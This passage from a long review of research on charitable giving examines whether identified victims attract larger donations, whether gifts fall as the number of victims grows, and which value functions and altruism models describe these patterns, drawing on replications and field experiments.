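Maier and colleagues also ran a replication of *Sympathy and callousness*, preregistering their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They found no identifiable victim effect. Identification accounted for 0.0% of the variation in donations (95% interval 0.0% to 0.3%), compared with 6% in the original Study 1. Even the top of that interval corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.11.

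One objection to Maier and colleagues' study is that the donations were hypothetical. In the original experiments, participants had five dollars in cash that they could keep. People who only have to name an amount can be equally generous whether they read about Rokia or see statistics, so the difference between the two conditions might disappear. Maier and colleagues also changed parts of the procedure, so their study tests the original result less directly than an exact replication would.

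Both points are fair, but they are weak objections unless they also apply to the positive results. Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical contributions in one study and real ones in another. If hypothetical answers can be evidence for the effect, they should also be some evidence against it when they fail to show it. The objection does explain why an exact replication with real money would be more useful than another online survey.

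Another reply is that the effect occurs only with certain kinds of victims, such as the photographed child in poverty that Lee and Feeley describe. Moche and colleagues used such a child in three of their experiments. In the first, 984 Americans imagined that a kindergarten was asking for money to buy Christmas gifts for 20 children from low-income families, and half of them saw a photograph of one of the children. The average stated gift was $64.20 with the photograph and $72.64 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The answers varied so widely that the photograph could have raised gifts by almost a fifth without the experiment detecting it.

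In the second experiment, with 1,194 people, Moche and colleagues added a third version with a few lines about Laura, a four-year-old whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. People who read about her said they would give $97.52, compared with $65.43 among those who saw only the photograph and $78.97 among those who saw neither. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .09).

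The third experiment, with 1,500 participants, was designed to make the effect appear. Participants who saw the child also imagined the child in detail on Christmas Day without a present. They reported more distress and sympathy than people who had seen no child, but did not offer significantly more money. The manipulation clearly affected participants' feelings, so a weak photograph can't explain the lack of a significant difference in offers.

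In the fourth experiment, participants said they would give less when the appeal identified a victim. Moche and colleagues had switched to an appeal about childhood cancer because earlier researchers had found the identifiable victim effect with it. Participants who read a letter from the parents of a named girl said they would give an average of $55.51 to a hospital treating 20 uninsured children, while those who read a description of the hospital's work said they would give $70.70. The girl in the letter had already died, so no donation could help her, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether people give more to an identified victim who can still be saved.

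A milder version of this problem affects the kindergarten experiments. The money always went to all 20 children, but the photograph showed only one of them. Kogut and Ritov had varied identification and number together and found that identification mattered mainly when the appeal was for a single victim. Their result suggests that a photograph of one child might do little to increase giving to a group of 20. The kindergarten findings are more relevant to charities that use a "poster child" to raise money for a general cause, because participants saw a similar appeal.

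*The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. It suggests that donors may respond in opposite ways. Less analytical donors might be moved by a single child, while those who want the greatest impact might prefer statistics, and the two reactions could cancel out on average. This is possible, but almost any null result can be explained this way afterwards. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers correctly predicted beforehand which donors would respond to which appeal.

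### Letters to real donors

Field experiments avoid the objection about hypothetical money because people who receive a charity's letter decide whether to give their own. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent letters to 25,797 past donors to a charity, some focusing on one identifiable victim and others on a statistical victim. Letters about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations. The result is consistent with a small increase, but not with anything like the doubling in the Rokia experiments, unless past donors behave very differently from students with $5 in hand.

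Lesner and Rasmussen also tracked the same people's donations to the charity's other campaigns. They found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced those donations, whichever victim it described. An experiment that counts only the replies to one letter can therefore overstate what the charity gains. For example, if a photograph persuades a donor to give $20 in March instead of in June, the experiment would count the $20 as a gain even though the donor's total giving hasn't changed.

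The most important evidence on the other side comes from a mailing by HelpAge India, a charity for elderly people. K. Sudhir, Subroto Roy and Mathew Cherian, then the charity's chief executive, varied the wording of letters to about 185,000 prospective donors and reported the results in *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving?* (2016). Donations were 110% higher when the letter asked for help for a named individual rather than an unnamed group, according to *Carefully choosing your words in a fundraising appeal can increase donations* (2016), an announcement by INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Donations were also 55% higher when the beneficiary shared the donor's religion, and 33% higher when the letter described the person as having fallen into poverty than when it described no past.

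The experiment was far larger than those in Pennsylvania and used real donations. Its beneficiaries were old, which is evidence against the idea that the effect requires a child. A second mailing, to more than 100,000 past donors, produced smaller percentage increases that were still statistically significant. Past donors may have settled habits or already feel sympathy for the cause, which could partly explain why Lesner and Rasmussen found so little effect.

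UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a later review of which findings hold up on repeat testing. The review left out the identifiable victim effect because the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The reviewers found that replications with null results were published about as often as those with positive ones. They warned that meta-analyses limited to published studies probably overstate effects, which is another reason to be careful with the .13 from the review of reviews.

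The Indian mailing is also a field experiment, and its sample is too large to dismiss the result as a fluke. But identification may not explain the result, because the letters compared one named person with an unnamed group. They changed both whether the victims were named and how many there were. Some or all of the 110% increase could have come from asking donors to help one person instead of several.

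## Do people give less to several victims than to one?

Kogut and Ritov varied identification and number separately, which the Indian mailing did not do. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem what they would give to save either one sick child or eight. Some students learned nothing more about the children. Others saw each child's age, age and name, or age, name and picture. The total cost of the drug the children needed was the same in every version.

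Students who saw names and pictures offered almost twice as much for one child as for eight, while those who saw no details offered about the same for both. Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern with another 112 students. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), they then tested 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels and could give any of it to a charity for children with cancer. The table shows the average gifts in shekels.

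| Experiment | One identified child | Eight identified children | One unidentified child | Eight unidentified children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 students, imagined gifts | 83.90 | 43.48 | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| 112 students, imagined gifts | 52.90 | 29.90 | 36.10 | 45.40 |
| 153 students, real gifts | 10.71 | 5.03 | 6.59 | 8.17 |

The number of children alone made no significant difference in any of the three experiments. Students showed the singularity effect only when they could see who the children were. With real money, the scope exponent (β) was −0.36 for identified children and 0.10 for unidentified ones.

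In the real-money experiment, pictures and names raised the average gift to one child by 4.12 shekels and lowered the average gift to eight children by 3.14. Both changes were statistically significant, so the usual explanation, that people give more when they see a single face, can't fully explain the result. Kogut and Ritov had not expected gifts to the group to fall. The drop may be a fluke, since identification hardly changed offers to the group in the first experiment. If so, the real-money experiment overstates the singularity effect.

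Other results also suggest a lot of noise. In the first experiment, students offered 26.45 shekels on average for a single two-year-old and 47.17 for a single child of unstated age. The difference was not significant, and each average comes from about 30 students. No known theory predicts that mentioning that a dying child is two would nearly halve donations.

### Is one child harder to save?

Because the total cost was the same, each of the eight families had to find only an eighth of the money, so students might have thought the families could manage without their help. But when Kogut and Ritov asked 166 other students how likely the appeal was to reach its target, the answers hardly differed between versions.

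They also ran a version with 67 students in which the drug cost 200,000 shekels for one child and 1,600,000 for eight. Students offered an average of 38.62 shekels for the child and 27.85 for the group, a difference that just reached statistical significance. A shekel now bought the same fraction of one child's treatment in both cases, so a donor had no strong reason to give the group more and no obvious reason to give it less.

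Two more experiments used real money and compared only identified children. In one, students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single child and 3.22 to a group of eight. In the other, they gave 9.50 to a single child and 5.60 to a group of seven. However, students who had to choose between the child and the group tended to favor the group.

The singularity effect seems to depend on need. Kogut and Ritov asked 227 students to fund a special study program for gifted two-year-olds. When the children's families were poor, students offered 79.58 shekels for one identified child and 33.04 for an identified group. When the appeal didn't mention the families' finances, offers were low and similar in every version. But for unidentified poor children, the gap was about as large in the opposite direction, with students offering 20.51 shekels for one child and 71.96 for a group. A few very large offers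 can shift averages like these a long way.

### A replication sixteen times larger

All these experiments used the same set of photographs and students from one university. In 2019 another team repeated the 112-person study with Americans recruited online, using materials that Kogut and Ritov supplied. The results, published in 2024, cover 1,835 people, or about 230 per group, compared with 28 in the original.

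The team found no effect of the number of children, identification, or the two combined. In the original study, the combination accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers. The replication was large enough to detect an effect accounting for less than 1%.

The replication differed from the original in ways that could have hidden an effect. Participants imagined they had earned $5 and chose how many whole dollars of it to give, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. The average offer was about $3, and roughly 36% of the people who saw identified American children offered the full $5. Someone who would have given $10 for one child and $5 for eight could only have offered $5 in either case. The team also blurred the photographs slightly.

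However, on the same $5 scale, participants who read that the identified children were Russian offered less than those who read that the children were American (*d* = 0.24). A measure that can detect a modest preference for compatriots should also be able to detect a singularity effect close to the size that Kogut and Ritov reported. Blurring is also a weak explanation, because an effect that disappears when a photograph is slightly blurred would matter little outside the laboratory.

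The change of country could explain why the singularity effect did not appear in the American sample, but a difference in collectivism does not easily explain it. Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found the effect among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whom they describe as more collectivist. Americans are usually classed as individualists, so if collectivism accounts for the difference, the American sample should have shown the effect too.

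The replication is strong evidence against a large, general singularity effect. But participants offered about the same for eight lives as for one when the total cost was the same, so it is no evidence that people adjust their giving well to the number of victims.

### From one child to two

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether giving starts to fall with the second victim. They showed each of 208 Swedish students a picture and description of Rokia, of a nine-year-old boy named Moussa, or of both. The average offer was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together, or 30% less. The difference was highly significant.

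With real money the drop was much smaller. Another 168 students, each holding 70 kronor they had just earned, gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. Västfjäll and colleagues call this difference significant (t = 1.67, p < .05), but it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in just one direction. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of about .10. The two-tailed figure is fairer because, although they predicted a fall, which is the usual justification for a one-tailed test, a rise was just as possible and would have been at least as interesting. The experiment gives weak evidence of a fall of about 12%.

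Their next study provides the best evidence for compassion fade. Each of 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight identified children in separate blocks, whose order varied between students. Each time, they decided how much of 70 kronor to give, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out. The average gifts were 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The downward trend was clear (p < .001) because comparing each student's own gifts removes the large differences in generosity between people. But the decline was small, with eight children receiving 14% less than one, which corresponds to a β of about −0.08.

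Sensors on the students' faces recorded activity in the zygomaticus major, the cheek muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. Västfjäll and colleagues treat this activity as a sign of positive feeling, either compassion for the children or anticipated pleasure in helping. It averaged 0.41 for one child, 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight, in standardized units. Activity in a frowning muscle showed no significant trend.

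The muscle readings don't closely match the donations. Nearly all of the decline in muscle activity came between one child and two, while gifts fell slightly more between two and eight than between one and two. The recordings covered only the first eight seconds after the pictures appeared. A student looking at eight children had about a second for each, which may partly explain the weaker response.

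### Describing the children as a family

In a further study, 131 students read about one, two or eight children and made hypothetical donations. Some saw separate photographs of unrelated children, while others saw the same children in one photograph and read that they were a family.

| Description | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 31.8 kronor | 25.9 kronor | 20.0 kronor |
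| A family | – | 32.9 kronor | 32.1 kronor |

Västfjäll and colleagues say that describing eight children as a family reversed compassion fade. Offers to the family were 60% higher than offers to eight unrelated children, but about the same as offers to one child. The description therefore removed the drop in giving but left complete scope insensitivity.

It's also unclear why giving didn't fall when the eight children were siblings. A shared photograph doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the drop, since Kogut and Ritov showed their eight children in a single group portrait and still found lower gifts than for one child. The word "family" may have made the children seem like a unit. It may also have suggested greater hardship, as students rated the need of the eight siblings at 3.8 out of 5 and that of the eight unrelated children at 2.9. With about 26 students in each group, the study can't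 separate these explanations.

The last study was about deaths instead of donations. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 American students to choose between two responses to a toxic leak from a derailed train. The first carried equal chances of 40 and 60 deaths. The second carried equal chances of 150 deaths and a better outcome. Depending on the version, the better outcome was either no deaths or the deaths of one, two or three engineers, who were named and pictured. About half the students chose the second response when its better outcome was no deaths. That fell to 34% when the better outcome was one engineer's death, and was 33% with two engineers and 40% with three.

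Adding the first engineer introduced an identified victim and also removed the only chance that nobody would die, so either change could explain the large drop. Many students who chose the second response said that this chance attracted them. An anonymous death might have deterred them just as much, but no group in the experiment faced one. The rise from 33% to 40% fits compassion fade, but it was not statistically significant.

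### Pandas

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports another real-money test. Researchers on an American campus paid 171 students $5 each and asked them to donate to help one, two or eight pandas, all named and pictured. The total sum needed was the same in each appeal. Across the whole sample, the number of pandas had no significant effect on donations.

The researchers then split the students by whether they considered themselves environmentalists. Non-environmentalists gave an average of $3.50 for one panda, $2.83 for two and $2.25 for eight. Environmentalists gave $2.50, $3.30 and $2.93, with no significant trend. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* had predicted this split, and two earlier studies in the same paper found a similar split with hypothetical donations. But students answered the question about environmentalism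 after donating. A student who had just given nothing to eight pandas might have been less likely to call herself an environmentalist, which could explain some of the difference.

Giving fell from one victim to two and again from two to eight in the results for the unrelated children, the students with facial sensors and the non-environmentalists. Slovic and Västfjäll co-wrote the papers behind all three results, so they are less independent than results from three separate laboratories would be.

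### The pooled evidence

Butts and colleagues combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people in *Helping one or helping many?* (2019). They found that people helped larger groups of victims less, both in what they said they would do and in what they did. They linked this to people expecting to feel less good about helping and thinking their help would have less impact.

The samples averaged 140 people. If the true effect is small (a *d* of 0.2), an experiment that divides 140 people between two appeals has about a one in five chance of detecting it, so many such experiments should fail to find it. If researchers left most of those failures unpublished, the pooled effect is too large. Maier and colleagues' reanalysis suggests this happened with the identifiable victim effect.

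Some of the pooled comparisons varied both the number of victims and whether they were identified. The meta-analysis is evidence that appeals about one person have tended to outperform appeals about many in published experiments. It is much weaker evidence that adding a second or an eighth identified victim lowers giving.

### Pictures and online campaigns

Moche and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans to imagine giving to the kindergarten appeal for Christmas presents. The appeal showed either one child or five, and the kindergarten had either 20 poor children or 200. Half the participants named a sum for the whole group. They offered an average of $58.81 when they saw one child and $55.33 when they saw five, a negligible difference. As in the earlier kindergarten experiments, the gift went to the whole group in both cases, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether people would give less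 to five children than to one.

The comparison between kindergarten sizes is more informative. The same participants offered an average of $38.94 for 20 children and $74.98 for 200 (β = 0.28), so offers rose with the number of children, though far less than in proportion. Compared directly, with about 495 people in each group, the two averages differ by almost four standard errors. Moche and colleagues report the difference as non-significant and conclude that people were insensitive to number, but their test used the spread of answers across the whole experiment. That included the other half of the participants, some of whom named enormous sums after answering an additional question.

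Donors on crowdfunding sites see many appeals at once, a situation that Butts and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis. In *Compassion for all*, Meier (2023) examined 64,024 campaigns from four countries on GoFundMe, the largest crowdfunding site for donations. He used image-recognition software to count the people in each campaign's main picture and compared campaigns in the same category with similar descriptions. None of his 256 statistical models showed that campaigns with more people in the picture raised significantly less.

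Many of the models showed a small increase in donations as the number of people pictured rose. Among campaigns picturing no more than twelve people, each additional person was typically associated with about $25 more in donations. The average campaign raised $4,390, so a campaign picturing eight people would raise about 4% more than one picturing a single person. Some models that allowed for a curved relationship and accounted for facial expressions showed much steeper increases at first, of around $500 per person in the United States.

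Meier presents the result as contradicting compassion fade, but he counted people in pictures, and a picture often shows people who don't need the money. A campaign for one girl's operation may show her with her parents and brothers, and Meier advises fundraisers to picture a sick child's whole family. More people in the picture may also mean more friends and relatives who see the campaign and give. The study is good evidence that fundraisers don't have to show one person alone, but it doesn't show what donors would give if eight girls needed the operation.

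Lindkvist and Luke (2022), in *Set Size and Donation Behavior*, varied the number of charities people could choose from rather than the number of victims. They offered 501 people a £0.25 bonus, which each person could keep or donate to a charity from a list of between two and 80. About 63% donated, and the length of the list made no meaningful difference. This counts against the idea that people stop giving when they have too many charities to choose from. The study doesn't directly test compassion fade, because a longer list doesn't mean that each charity helps more people.

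### A fall or a flat line?

The next table shows how much the larger group in each design received relative to a single victim. The kindergarten design instead compares 200 children with 20.

| Comparison | Gifts | Larger group's gift, relative to the smaller | Best supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, seven or eight identified children | Real | 47–59% | Fall, in small samples |
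| Kogut and Ritov, eight unidentified children | Real | 124%, not significant | Flat |
| American replication, eight children | Imagined | About 100% | Flat |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, two children | Real | 88% | Weak evidence of a fall |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, eight children, same donors | Real | 86% | Small fall |
| Eight pandas, non-environmentalists | Real | 64% | Fall in a subgroup |
| Eight pandas, environmentalists | Real | 117%, not significant | Flat |
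| Moche and colleagues, 200 children | Imagined | 193% | Weak rise |
| Meier, people in the picture | Real | Slightly over 100% | Neither, since beneficiaries may not differ |
| Lindkvist and Luke, charities on offer | Real | No difference | Neither, since victims don't differ |

In the table, gifts fell only when appeals identified all the victims. When appeals gave only a number, gifts stayed flat or rose a little, much as they did for birds and flood defenses. Compassion fade therefore poorly describes how people respond to a death toll, though writers often apply the term to famines and genocides.

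Studies of identified victims disagree partly because they differ in sample size and in whether the gifts were real. Each experiment with real gifts had fewer than 200 participants, while the large replication used hypothetical gifts. An experiment that gave real money to several hundred people per group, and asked each group to help one, two or eight children with equal needs and equally clear photographs, would do more to settle the question than another meta-analysis. Until then, it is plausible that people give 10% or 15% less to several identified victims than to one, but hard to believe that they give half as much.

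## Which mathematical models describe how giving depends on numbers?

Most experiments on identified victims compare two or three group sizes, typically from one to eight victims. A value function is a formula for the value a person places on saving any number of lives, so researchers can also use it to make predictions about numbers that no experiment has tested. Each function in the table describes a donor who would give £10 to save one life. N is the number saved, R is the number at risk, and log N is the base-10 logarithm, which is 1 for ten lives and 4 for 10,000.

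| Value function | Formula | 1 life | 10 lives | 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £10 × N | £10 | £100 | £100,000 |
| Power | £10 × N^0.19 | £10 | £15.50 | £57.50 |
| Logarithmic | £10 × (1 + 0.55 log N) | £10 | £15.50 | £32 |
| Inverted U | £10 × (1 + 0.75 log N − 0.2 (log N)²) | £10 | £15.50 | £8 |
| Share saved, if everyone at risk is saved | £10 × N/R | £10 | £10 | £10 |

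With these constants, the power, logarithmic and inverted-U curves agree at one and ten lives, but at 10,000 lives the highest curve is about seven times the lowest. An experiment with one, two and eight children is therefore poor evidence of how the same people would respond to a famine.

### Numbing and the reference point

The power and logarithmic curves both describe psychophysical numbing. Each tenfold increase in lives multiplies the gift by about 1.55 on the power curve and adds £5.50 on the logarithmic curve. Both curves resemble the one that prospect theory uses for gains.

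Prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point, and the choice of that point can matter more than the curve. In the example from Västfjäll and colleagues, a donation saves one woman while 87 other people remain in danger. If the donor starts from nobody saved, the woman is the first life saved, which is worth £10 on the power curve. If the donor starts from 88 deaths and the same curve applies to deaths, reducing the toll to 87 is worth £10 × (88^0.19 − 87^0.19), or about 5p. The curve doesn't explain why a donor would adopt one reference point over the other.

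### When the curve turns down

Västfjäll and colleagues propose that value can rise, level off and then fall as numbers grow. They drew this inverted U without giving an equation, so the formula in the table is only one way to write it. That formula peaks at about £17 for 75 lives.

They compare the pattern to eating, where the first mouthfuls are worth a lot and further food eventually becomes unpleasant. But a diner gets full because one person eats all the food, whereas helping seven children in an appeal doesn't reduce the eighth child's need, so the comparison describes the donor's feelings, if anything.

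The location of the peak is also unclear. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that feelings may peak at a single victim, but their modified value function rises for a while before it falls. Unless a researcher specifies the peak in advance, an inverted U can fit almost any result from comparing two group sizes, since gifts could rise before the peak, fall after it or be equal on either side.

A test for an inverted U also has to show both a rise and a fall. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler looked for this shape in brain responses to lives at risk abroad by comparing the average response to the three middle group sizes with the average for the smallest and largest. A curve that rises quickly and then levels off would also pass this test. For example, responses of 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.7 average 2.8 in the middle and 1.9 at the ends, even though they never fall. Their plots do show lower responses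 for the largest groups, which is better evidence of a downturn than the test.

### Separating the number from the share

A donor who considers only the share of at-risk people saved gives £10 to any project that saves everyone at risk, however many people that is. If the number at risk stays the same, this donor gives in proportion to the number saved.

A more general formula allows both the number and the share to matter:

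value = k × N^β × (N/R)^γ

Here γ measures how strongly the share saved affects value. An experimenter can estimate β by varying the number of people at risk while always saving everyone. To estimate γ, she can keep the number saved fixed and vary the number at risk. If she instead fixes the number at risk and varies the number saved, the share changes too, so she can estimate only their sum, β + γ. The bird survey used this last design, so its exponent of 0.02 is an estimate of β + γ.

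Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a treatment must save to merit a fixed amount of funding. Under this formula, that number rises in proportion to R^(γ/(β+γ)). Someone who requires twice as many lives for a disease with ten times as many potential victims has a γ/(β+γ) of about 0.3. Her β and γ could be 0.7 and 0.3, or equally 0.07 and 0.03. We can therefore infer from her answer how much weight she gives the share relative to the number, but not how much she cares about either.

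### Fitting the flood payments

The imagined budgets for flood protection are useful for comparing curves because they cover a much wider range than most donation experiments. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler give the average payment per person for four of the six UK projects. Their averages across all six imply that the other two received roughly £32,000 for 274 people and £57,000 for 5,273.

Fitting a power curve to all six averages, by least squares on their logarithms, gives about £12,000 × N^0.19. The two end points alone give the same exponent, β = 0.19. The best-fitting logarithmic curve is about £5,500 + £14,800 × log N.

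| Lives saved | Average payment | Power curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,200 | £12,000 | £5,500 |
| 5 | £14,900 | £16,200 | £15,800 |
| 32 | £23,100 | £23,000 | £27,700 |
| 274 | about £32,000 | £34,400 | £41,500 |
| 5,273 | about £57,000 | £60,000 | £60,500 |
| 10,812 | £76,100 | £68,700 | £65,100 |

The power curve fits better than the logarithmic curve. Its predictions are within about 10% of every payment, and its sum of squared errors is about a quarter as large. The logarithmic curve does worst for a single life, where it predicts less than half of what people paid. It also predicts too much for intermediate numbers of lives and too little for the largest. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's logarithmic model is good evidence that payments rose with the number of lives, but not that the relationship is logarithmic.

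Neither curve fits the first or last step well. The power curve predicts that people will pay 35% more for five lives than for one, but they paid only 13% more. Between 5,273 and 10,812 lives, it predicts a rise of about 14%, but payments rose by about a third. With 25 participants, these gaps could easily be noise. The £100,000 cap is a more systematic problem and probably lowered β.

A curve that fits the averages also may not describe any individual. Suppose each participant pays nothing for projects below a personal threshold and £80,000 for every project above it. If the thresholds vary enough, the average payment will rise smoothly even though each participant's payments jump only once. Researchers would need to fit each person's payments separately to rule this out.

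### Valuation by feeling and by calculation

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed that how much a value function bends depends on whether people judge worth by feeling or by calculation. People who rely on feeling react strongly to the difference between nothing and something but hardly at all to further increases, so their value function is almost a step. People who rely on calculation respond more evenly to each increase, so their value function is closer to a straight line.

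A compact formula with these properties is

value = A^α × N^(1−α)

where A is the strength of the feeling that the cause evokes and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on feeling. At α = 1 the value is A for any number of lives above zero. At α = 0 it is simply N. In between, it is a power curve with β = 1 − α, so the flood payments would correspond to an α of 0.81. That figure only restates β, since nobody measured how much the participants relied on feeling. The model makes a real prediction only when something other than the payments, such as the wording of an appeal, changes α.

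If the two kinds of value are added instead of multiplied, with a fixed sum for feeling plus a constant amount per life for calculation, every additional life should raise payments equally. But in the flood task, each additional life raised the average payment by about £420 between one life and five, about £300 between five and 32, and less than £40 between 32 and 274. The multiplied version fits these payments far better.

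Västfjäll and colleagues report that in the article's panda experiment, people who saw photographs of the animals did not donate significantly more to help four than to help one. This fits a step function, but one to four is a narrow range. Under a power function with a β of 0.19, gifts for four pandas would be only 30% higher than for one, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

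Another of the article's experiments tested the role of feeling more directly. Participants either reported their feelings about emotionally charged topics or solved numerical problems, then said what they would pay for five or ten Madonna CDs. The number of CDs made less difference to those who had reported feelings. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the article, with a mixed outcome. Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated a different experiment and found, as in the original, that monetary value mattered less to people receiving music books than to people receiving cash. The effect accounted for about 1% of the variation, compared with 2% in the original. This result supports the general idea, but the effect is small and the experiment didn't involve helping anyone.

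Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020), in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, object that experiments of this kind usually compare only two amounts and assume that zero is worth nothing. They argue that quick, effortless judgments rely on rank. A shopper can see at once that 256 gigabytes of storage is more than 128, and 128 more than 64, but needs some effort to notice that the gap between 128 and 256 is twice the gap between 64 and 128.

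If a buyer values tablets only by how they rank on storage, each step up the list adds the same value. With tablets of 64, 128 and 256 gigabytes, the first step adds 64 gigabytes and the second adds 128, so each gigabyte seems to be worth less at the top. If the middle tablet has 192 gigabytes instead, each gigabyte seems to be worth more at the top. The shape of the curve relating value to storage therefore depends on which options the seller lists.

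The same could be true of the flood payments, because each participant valued projects whose numbers of lives were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose participants judged each UK project half by its rank among the six and half by how far its number lay between the smallest and largest. Given the observed payments for one life and 10,812 lives, this rule predicts £19,500 for five lives, £25,900 for 32, £32,900 for 274 and £53,700 for 5,273. These predictions are about as close to the average payments as the power curve's, although the rule takes both end points from the data. Schley and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to treat 0.19 as a fixed feature of how people value lives. An experimenter could test this by replacing the project for 32 people with one for 3,000 and seeing whether the payment for 274 falls.

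### Warm glow and flat gifts

The economist James Andreoni's model of warm glow starts from what donors get out of giving. In his 1990 article "Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods", a donor's satisfaction depends on her own spending *x*, the total *G* that everyone gives to the cause, and her own gift *g*:

satisfaction = U(x, G, g)

Someone who cares only about *x* and *G* is a pure altruist. If the government taxes her £1 and gives it to the cause, she should cut her own gift by £1, which leaves both *x* and *G* unchanged. Someone who also gets a warm glow from giving might not cut her gift by the full £1, because the government's donation doesn't give her that feeling.

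If the glow comes only from the act of giving, the number of people helped has no effect on the gift. The table compares three donors who each have £100 and give £*g* of it. They all get satisfaction ln(100 − *g*) from the money they keep, where ln is the natural logarithm, but they differ in what else they value. *n* is the number of people each pound helps.

| What else the donor values | Added satisfaction | Gift if £1 helps one person | Gift if £1 helps ten people |
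|---|---|---|---|
| The act of giving | 0.25 × ln(g) | £20 | £20 |
| People helped, each adding less than the last | 0.25 × ln(n × g) | £20 | £20 |
| People helped, each counting equally | 0.0125 × n × g | £20 | £92 |

The second donor gets no warm glow, but her gift is also flat. When each pound helps ten times as many people, each person helped adds a tenth as much to her satisfaction, so the two changes cancel exactly. A flat gift is therefore consistent with warm glow but weak evidence for it. A better test would be to ask both donors what they would pay for an all-or-nothing project that saves either one person or ten. The second donor would pay more to save ten, while the first would pay the same amount in both cases.

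Warm glow predicts a flat response only if the glow doesn't vary with the number helped. *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (Hsee, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2006), a book chapter based on the earlier article, treats a donation as a source of moral satisfaction. How much more someone gives for four animals than for one then depends on how much satisfaction the other three add. A donor might feel somewhat prouder of saving four, and a warm-glow model would then need its own value function relating satisfaction to the number saved.

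### The altruism weight

Researchers who build computational models of helping mostly study choices about money for oneself and one other person. Many use a version of a model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which ω is the altruism weight:

value = (1 − ω) × own payoff + ω × other's payoff

In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) fitted this formula to the choices of 44 students in Zurich. Each student made 540 choices between two ways of dividing tokens with an anonymous partner, and some choices counted for real money. The average ω was 0.18 when the student had more than the partner and 0.10 when the student had less. The study mainly tested a weak electrical current applied to the scalp, which raised the average ω from 0.13 to 0.15 at one frequency.

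For example, suppose a student has 24 tokens, their partner has 74, and the student can change these amounts to 20 and 90. The student would lose 4 tokens and the partner would gain 16, so the change in value is −4 × (1 − ω) + 16 × ω. This is zero at ω = 0.2. At ω = 0.10 it is −2, so the student should usually refuse.

The model says "usually" because people don't always choose the option with the higher value. A softmax rule turns the difference in value, D, into a probability of choosing the generous option:

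probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

The parameter λ measures how consistently a person chooses the option they value more. When λ is 0, they choose at random, and when λ is high, they almost always choose the better option. If λ is 0.5, a student with a D of −2 chooses generously 27% of the time. Separating ω from λ matters because someone who starts choosing more randomly may make more generous choices without caring any more about the partner.

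### Evidence accumulation

Evidence-accumulation models, also called drift-diffusion models, predict both the outcome of a choice and how long it takes. The decision-maker gathers noisy evidence for and against an offer, accepting if the total reaches an upper threshold and refusing if it reaches a lower one. When the evidence is weaker, choices are slower and less consistent because noise has more influence on the outcome.

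Bas, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, used such a model for choices between an offer and a default of $20 each for the participant and a partner. Apart from a constant and the noise, the evidence at each moment is

w_self × own gain + w_other × partner's gain − w_fairness × gap between the two

with gains measured from the default in units of $10. The average weights across 28 participants were 0.97, 0.22 and 0.35. An offer of $13 for the participant and $35 for the partner therefore produces −0.68 for the participant's loss, +0.33 for the partner's gain and −0.77 for unfairness. The total of −1.12 pushes towards refusal.

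The partners faced a risk of having to hold a hand in ice water, and could use the money to reduce that risk. When the risk was about 80% instead of 20%, participants put more weight on the partner's gain and less on their own gain and on fairness. The weights therefore depend on how badly one person needs help, but the experiment didn't vary how many people needed it.

*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (Teoh, Yao and colleagues, 2020) added eye movements to a similar model. While a participant looks at one person's payoff, the model reduces the influence of the other payoff by a factor θ. Making participants look at the partner's payoff increased generosity, but only under time pressure. Here too, each choice affected a single anonymous partner.

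Hu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate evidence-accumulation model, but it did worse than the softmax version on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. In their simulations, changing the threshold or the speed of accumulation had similar effects on choices, so they could not separate the two using their data.

### Adding people up

None of these experiments shows how to combine the payoffs of several other people, so a modeler who applies a fitted altruism weight to a group has to assume a rule. Adding the payoffs makes value proportional to the number of people, N, while averaging them makes value independent of N. Multiplying a typical payoff by N^β gives results between these two if β is between 0 and 1. If β is negative, value falls as N grows, which is compassion fade.

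The assumption about how strangers' gains combine can matter far more than the fitted weight. Suppose someone with an ω of 0.10 can give up 4 tokens so that each of N strangers gets one. Her own loss counts as 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and each stranger's token counts as 0.1. If she adds the strangers' gains, giving becomes worthwhile once there are more than 36 of them. With a power rule and β = 0.19, it takes about 155 million strangers. If she averages their gains, giving is never worthwhile. All three rules make the same predictions when there is only one stranger, so choices about a single recipient can't distinguish between them.

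## What psychological processes could produce these patterns?

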